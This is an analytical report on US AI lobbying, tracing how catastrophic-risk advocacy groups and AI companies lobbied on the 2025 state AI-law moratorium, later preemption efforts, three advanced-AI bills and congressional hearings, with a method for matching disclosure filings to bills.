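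Even a small group may make a difference by opposing a measure that nobody else is watching. On the same 98 issues, businesses that faced opposition were less likely than citizen groups to achieve their goals. On the rare issues where nobody opposed them, businesses were much more likely to succeed than other unopposed advocates. Measures that few people watch may be common in technical legislation. Dizikes (2023) reports Kim's finding that most companies lobby on trade policy for provisions covering specific parts of their products, which outsiders can easily miss.

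The subsidy theory predicts that the risk groups will achieve most in offices that already worry about advanced AI, by supplying technical help those offices lack. ControlAI's briefings look more like an attempt to persuade. Persuasion could still work if many members have not yet formed a view on superintelligence, but the theory gives less reason to expect success.

How long a group lasts also matters. In earlier research, Berry found that liberal citizen groups succeeded partly by working on the same issues year after year, until congressional staff and reporters knew whom to call. The Center for AI Policy ran short of money about two years after it first registered, so it had little time to build that kind of reputation.

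### Where the evidence divides

The strongest challenge to the 98-issue study comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared the positions of about 30 leading interest groups and ten industries with public opinion on more than 2,000 policy questions. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reports that the positions of these organized interests predicted policy much better than the public's did. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Extra spending could make little difference when organized groups oppose each other, even if organized groups as a whole outweigh the unorganized public. If so, a catastrophic-risk group could gain a good deal by organizing to lobby, but less by doubling its budget afterward.

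Researchers also disagree about whether money works equally well for both sides. Spending gave neither side a reliable advantage on most of the 98 issues. But Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying on the failed 2009 climate bill was significantly more effective when it came from companies that expected to lose money from the bill than from those that expected to gain. If lobbying on AI rules works the same way, AI companies have a larger advantage than their spending suggests. One climate bill is weak evidence for that, and some AI companies say they want regulation.

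The value of persistent lobbying is also uncertain. Lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues lasted at least six years, and some advocates got results only after a long wait. But Kang found that of the 493 energy policies that failed in 2007 and 2008, only two became law in the next four years. Both were meant to prevent oil spills, and Congress passed them after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. The only industry coalitions that had lobbied on them in 2007 and 2008 had opposed them.

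## Tracing filings to particular bills and hearings

The clearest recent win for the risk groups' side came on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from H.R. 1, the Republican tax and spending bill. Meta and Microsoft wanted the moratorium, and Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbied on the bill. But most of the evidence indicates that the result was due to Republican politicians and conservative activists, who were worried about child safety, states' rights and the power of large technology companies.

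### How to trace a bill

A researcher can trace a bill in six steps:

1. Identify the exact provision and how its text changed along the way.
2. Search the free text of LD-2 reports for the bill's number, its title and the ordinary words for its subject, and list every client that turns up.
3. Look up each client's position in its public statements, since the form doesn't ask for it.
4. Put letters, deals, hearings and votes in order by date, along with the dates of the filings.
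5. Record what happened to the provision, which may differ from what happened to the bill.
6. List the other explanations for the outcome, and ask whether it would have been the same without the lobbying.

The search in step 2 is easy to get wrong. Bill numbers restart with each two-year Congress, so H.R. 1 in the previous Congress was a different bill, on energy. Titles also recur. The TEST AI Act is S. 1633 in the current Congress, but a *Lobbying Report* from January 2026 lists the expired version, S. 3162. Three bills from this Congress have similar names: the AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113), the GUARDRAILS Act (S. 4216) and the GUARD Act (S. 3062).

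Some reports name no bill. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* for the last quarter of 2025 describes its subjects only in phrases such as "artificial intelligence, copyright", so a search by bill number would miss all $890,000 of that quarter's lobbying.

Step 5 matters because H.R. 1 became law without the moratorium. Anyone who recorded only that the bill passed would wrongly count it as a win for the companies that wanted the moratorium. A bill can also pass with little help from the organizations that listed it. Encode and Meta both listed the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. It had wide support in both parties and an endorsement from Melania Trump, as Woolf noted in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, so it would probably have passed without either of them.

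### What the moratorium would have done

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). The House put a ten-year version into H.R. 1. With a few exemptions, it would have stopped states from enforcing any law that regulates AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

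The Senate needed a different version because Republicans were using a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a budget bill, and the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have too little to do with the budget. On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee released text that made the moratorium a condition of federal funding, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that the Senate parliamentarian accepted Senator Ted Cruz's proposal under the rule.

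The change also gave opponents a new argument that states with AI laws could lose access to the whole $42 billion federal broadband program, although the bill provided only $500 million for AI deployment. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) lists the link to broadband among the main reasons the effort failed.

Supporters argued that companies couldn't follow 50 sets of rules and that the confusion would help China. Some also saw a pause as a way to make Congress act. Senator Todd Young, who has worked on AI standards legislation, called it a "hand-forcing mechanism" and apparently wanted it to last only until the end of Trump's term, according to IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*. Opponents replied that the bill would cancel state protections without adding federal ones.

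### Which reports name it

Four second-quarter reports show how differently organizations can describe lobbying on the same bill:

| Organization | What its report says about H.R. 1 | Position on the moratorium | Signed or posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Preemption of state AI laws; digital infrastructure grants | Probably opposed | July 21 |
| Demand Progress | Preemption of state AI laws | Probably opposed | July 17 |
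| Anthropic | Provisions related to AI | Opposed | August 1 |
| Meta | The bill's title only | Supported | July 21 |

Encode's entry in a record published by the U.S. Senate is the most informative. Sunny Gandhi lobbied only the Senate on preemption and digital infrastructure grants, while Adam Billen lobbied both chambers on preemption. The mention of grants fits the Senate's version, so at least some of Encode's work probably took place after June 5.

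The print version of Demand Progress's *Lobbying Report* omits the client's name, but readers can identify the progressive advocacy group from the lobbyists listed. The group entered H.R. 1 under five issue codes, but only two people did the lobbying. The report spells one surname two ways, so a careless count would find three.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* lists the AI provisions without a position on them, so the company's position is clear only from its public opposition. The date suggests that this is the amended version of its second-quarter report. One of its four lobbyists, Jared Powell, had been chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who until January 2025 chaired the House committee that added the moratorium. The House bill included the moratorium despite that connection.

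Meta's *Lobbying Report* is the hardest to interpret. It lists H.R. 1 among a dozen other bills and rules, next to "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence", and names 13 lobbyists for the whole entry. Because H.R. 1 was also a tax bill, Meta could have had reasons other than the moratorium to list it. The evidence of Meta's position comes from Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), which described the moratorium as the top priority for companies including Meta and Microsoft.

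ARI publicly opposed the moratorium, and Legis1 lists H.R. 1 among the bills ARI had lobbied on. No group on the core list is known to have named the moratorium in a filing. Legis1's summary of the AI Policy Network's 2025 lobbying subjects includes testing, liability and stopping the spread of dangerous models, but not state laws.

Several trade groups supported the moratorium. Chip Pickering, who runs the trade association Incompas, lobbied for it on behalf of members including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* and PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Both articles rely on one Financial Times report, so they should count as a single source. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supported the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.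 The next step is to check the associations' second-quarter reports for the provision.

None of the four reports in the table existed when the Senate voted.

### How the moratorium lost

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | Cruz raises the idea at a Senate hearing |
| By May 21 | A bipartisan group of state attorneys general objects |
| May 22 | The House passes H.R. 1 with the moratorium |
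| June 3 | Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene says she didn't know it was in the bill |
| June 5 | The Senate version ties it to federal funding |
| June 18 | Senators Marsha Blackburn and Maria Cantwell hold a discussion with two attorneys general |
| June 29 | Blackburn and Cruz agree on a five-year version |
| June 30 | Blackburn withdraws and files an amendment to remove the whole provision |
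| July 1 | The Senate adopts her amendment, 99–1 |

The result was far less certain than the margin suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 Democrats needed four of them. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, counted Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul as opponents on the evening of June 30, which made 50 votes. Susan Collins then joined them. Woolf also names Ron Johnson as a rebel, and if his vote was firm, Blackburn's return gave opponents a majority even without Collins. In either case, opponents already had enough votes to remove the provision when nearly all the other Republicans, including Cruz, joined them.

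Blackburn's decision therefore most needs explaining. She was one of four Republican senators who had opposed the moratorium from the start, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Her deal with Cruz would have exempted state laws protecting children and artists only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. According to IAPP's other account, she reversed course because of a letter from 130 organizations, which warned that this wording could still defeat state child-safety laws. Cruz wouldn't remove the words, so she backed out of the deal.

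Nguyen gives a larger role to the podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis. They spent June 30 urging listeners to call their senators, and Davis said that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also phoned Blackburn to promise his audience's support. Her office disputed that he had changed her mind.

Both accounts could be true. The letter gave Blackburn a specific objection to the text, and the calls made it safer for other Republicans to agree with her. The letter fits her stated reasons better than the calls do. Her article *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* presented the vote as a victory for children, creators and conservatives.

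Opposition from Republican state officials also mattered. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that a majority of Republican governors had written to Congress against the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 17 of them, along with 40 attorneys general. Their letters gave Republican senators a reason to object that did not sound Democratic.

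But letters alone hadn't worked in the House. *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (Gorecki, Chun and Singer, 2025) reported the attorneys general's objections on May 21, and the House passed the bill the next day. Greene's admission suggests that some members had not noticed the provision.

The moratorium lost one of its best chances of passing when Trump didn't publicly endorse it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House AI adviser David Sacks backed it, and Cruz said Trump had privately praised the five-year compromise. But Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reports that Trump never took a specific position in public. Davis says he texted Trump to advise staying neutral. Nobody outside the White House can confirm that Trump stayed neutral because of this advice, but a public endorsement that night could well have persuaded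 some Republicans to keep supporting the moratorium.

### What the risk groups added

Americans for Responsible Innovation's (ARI's) known work on the moratorium was extensive, and most of it didn't require an LDA report. ARI published an analysis of the state laws at risk and publicized a letter against the moratorium from 260 state lawmakers, split almost evenly between the parties. It also helped gather more than 25,000 petitions and, according to its *GOP state lawmakers push back on AI law moratorium*, drew eight Republican state lawmakers to a press conference.

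ARI supplied research and organization to people who already agreed with it, which is the kind of help Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying describes. It may also have made Republican opposition more visible. Better evidence would be a draft showing that ARI wrote the lawmakers' letter, or a statement from a senator's aide that the analysis had changed the office's position.

Officials at three of the risk groups credited others. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that events went "basically" as Bannon and Davis had described them. Chris MacKenzie of ARI pointed to Hawley's early opposition. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that by about one in the morning, everyone had realized there weren't enough votes. These statements are useful evidence because advocacy groups rarely pass up credit for a victory, but they may also have been tactful, since the groups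 will need conservative allies again.

Extinction played little part in the public argument. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the moratorium's removal mainly because states could still regulate the most dangerous systems, but complained that Blackburn was focused on the wrong threats, such as child safety.

Encode reported $50,000 in lobbying for the quarter, covering all its issues. *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025) puts Meta's lobbying at $19.79 million for the first three quarters of 2025, a quarterly average of about 130 times Encode's amount. But Encode's side only had to block a new measure that Meta's side needed to get through a divided party.

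The evidence supports the claim that the risk groups took part in a winning coalition. Claiming that the moratorium would have passed without them would require evidence that they changed a vote or got someone else to change one. The case is better evidence of the limits of the companies' influence. Large budgets and help from senior White House officials were not enough to get them a measure they badly wanted, at least when Republicans were divided and Anthropic opposed it.

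### Preemption since July 2025

By August, after five states had passed significant AI laws, OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing another push to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Cruz told Politico in September that the moratorium was "not at all dead".

On September 16 a House member introduced H.R. 5388, which combined a national AI framework with a temporary moratorium on certain state laws. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 5388* (2025) shows no companies lobbying on it. Companies may still have been interested, since Quiver warns that its data may be late or incomplete, and a company could lobby for preemption for months without naming this bill.

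In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the think tank Center for American Progress. Legis1 reports that Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025, and the defense bill was almost certainly the second time. Blackburn's reversal in July can't explain the second rejection. The failure of preemption on two different bills suggests that the opposition was broader than one senator.

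Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on December 11, 2025. The order provided for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* notes that the order gave Sacks a role in organizing that effort. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

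The companies' lobbying may not have caused the order, even though the order came after they shifted to the White House. They had access, as Bloomberg Government describes a televised meeting the day before at which lobbyist Bruce Mehlman and technology executives met Trump and Lutnick. But the requests mentioned in the article concerned American dominance in AI, including more exports of chips and tools. Sacks and Lutnick had also supported blocking state laws since at least June, so the administration may not have needed persuading.

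OpenAI's report for that quarter has a tick for the White House Office beside the words "artificial intelligence". The tick doesn't show whether the company was lobbying for the order, for data centers or for government contracts.

Claypool attributes the industry's power to money. He counts more than $1.1 billion in technology-sector political spending, lobbying and gifts since the start of the 2024 election cycle. That total is a poor measure of pressure for preemption, because about a third of it is Elon Musk's political spending and the lobbying portion covers every issue. The total also includes $50 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Open Philanthropy, which has funded many of the people and institutions that warn about AI risk.

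The dispute continued into 2026, when Legis1 named Cruz and Representative Jay Obernolte as supporters of preemption and Representative Doris Matsui as one of those who wanted states to keep their authority. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

A group's position on one version of a bill may not carry over to the next. In MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, ARI president Brad Carson objected to the 2025 moratorium because it was too broad and offered no federal rules. He did not rule out overriding a specific set of state laws as part of a national framework. ARI could therefore lobby for a bill that contains preemption if the bill also creates such a framework.

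### Three bills on advanced AI

The AI Policy Network has named three bills that are closer to catastrophic risk than the moratorium was:

| Bill | Sponsors include | What it would do | Groups known to have named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | Create an Energy Department program to test advanced AI, which developers would have to join before deploying it | AI Policy Network |
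| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919) | Darin LaHood, John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Josh Gottheimer | Have the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft | AI Policy Network, American Security Fund |
| Chip Security Act (S. 1705, H.R. 3447) | Tom Cotton, Bill Huizenga | Require ways to verify the location of exported advanced chips | AI Policy Network, American Security Fund |

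A July 2025 *Lobbying Report* for client 57350 also lists the second and third bills. The client may be the American Security Fund, because their lists are so similar. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Report* for client 70987, probably the Alliance for Secure AI Action, also lists the Chip Security Act.

**The AI Risk Evaluation Act** is the most ambitious of the three. The AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* for early 2026 shows that its lobbyist Ethan Saxon was once deputy chief of staff to Blumenthal, one of the bill's sponsors, so he can probably get a meeting there easily. But Blumenthal was drafting a licensing plan for AI in 2023, two years before the network registered, so his sponsorship is weak evidence that its lobbyists persuaded him. They could still have helped with the text or looked for more supporters.

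The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act fits the network's timeline better. The network's registration took effect on April 15, 2025, and the bill had appeared by the end of June. The network could have suggested a short bill in those ten weeks, but House members could easily have started drafting it before April. An early draft with comments from the network's staff would be much stronger evidence of its involvement than the dates are.

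The Chip Security Act has the widest appeal, so any one group's influence on it is the hardest to detect. A member who cares only about competition with China has reason enough to support it. Legis1 reports that concern over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek made both parties more eager to enforce export controls in January 2025, before the AI Policy Network registered. Searching filings by bill number may also miss the bill's opponents, since Nvidia's lobbying firm described its work that year only as concerning trade in semiconductors.

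The AI Policy Network still listed all three bills in July 2026, which suggests they had not yet become law. But filers also list bills that expired years ago, so the list of actions on Congress.gov is the only reliable source for a bill's status.

Bills like these often pass as part of the annual defense bill. Between April and July 2026, the network added that year's House and Senate defense bills, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784, to the entry that names the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919). Its *Lobbying Report* doesn't explain why, but the network may have wanted the act's text included in the defense bill. Searching the final defense law for "H.R. 3919" could not show whether that happened, because a bill loses its number when Congress merges it into another. The researcher has to compare the wording section by section and check for changes that weakened it.

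Outdated bill lists can also mislead anyone tracing the defense bill by number. Skyline Capitol's July 2026 report for client 70987 lists H.R. 3838 and S. 2296, the previous year's versions.

### Who testified

Committees choose their witnesses, so an invitation is a sign that someone in Congress wants to hear from an organization. The four hearings below were among the more prominent ones on AI in 2025:

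| Hearing | AI and technology companies | Core risk groups | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Science subcommittee on DeepSeek, April | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Senate Commerce on AI competition, May | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| House China committee on AI leadership, June | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee on chatbots, September | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The witness lists are less lopsided than the filings. Companies supplied five of the 16 witnesses (31 percent), compared with 82 percent of lobbyist–client pairs. The core risk groups supplied one witness (6 percent), though their 13 known pairs make up only about 0.2 percent of all pairs working on AI.

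Four hearings are too few to give a reliable percentage, and the result depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Without the chatbot hearing, where the witnesses were mainly parents, companies' share rises to 45 percent. A count covering 2025 and 2026 should include every hearing that meets a fixed rule, such as having "artificial intelligence" or an AI product in its title, so that the researcher can't pick the ones that favor a conclusion.

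Cruz raised the moratorium at the Senate Commerce hearing in May. All four witnesses came from companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz how hard it would be to comply with 50 sets of rules. No one from a risk group, a state government or a child-safety organization testified. The companies lost the vote on the moratorium eight weeks later.

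The June hearing is the best evidence that Congress had noticed a core group. Mark Beall testified for the AI Policy Network alongside Jack Clark of Anthropic, about ten weeks after the network's registration took effect. The committee's chairman, Moolenaar, was one of the sponsors of the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. The network's lobbyist Liam Anderson had worked for Mike Gallagher, the committee's first chairman.

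Neither of the network's reports for the first half of 2026 lists Beall as a lobbyist, though Woolf describes him as its president of government affairs. He may not have met the definition of a lobbyist in those months. Anyone measuring the network's presence from the filings alone would miss one of its most visible representatives.

Legis1 says that hearings had "intensified focus on existential risks" and that lawmakers were explicitly discussing "loss of control" of AI, but it describes the two hearings it names as about competition with China and gaps in export controls. The transcripts are a better source because they show whether a member or a witness raised the subject first. A member who brings it up unprompted may already have been worried about it. To connect a member's question to a particular group, a researcher would need more specific evidence, such as a phrase or statistic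 that the group had used in a briefing shortly before.

Hawley chaired the September hearing, where the witnesses included Megan Garcia, who had written to Congress against the moratorium after her son's death. Later that month, he and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act. The parents testified about chatbots harming children, and the bill also covers much larger dangers, so the timing doesn't prove a connection, but it makes it hard to credit the bill to the catastrophic-risk groups alone.
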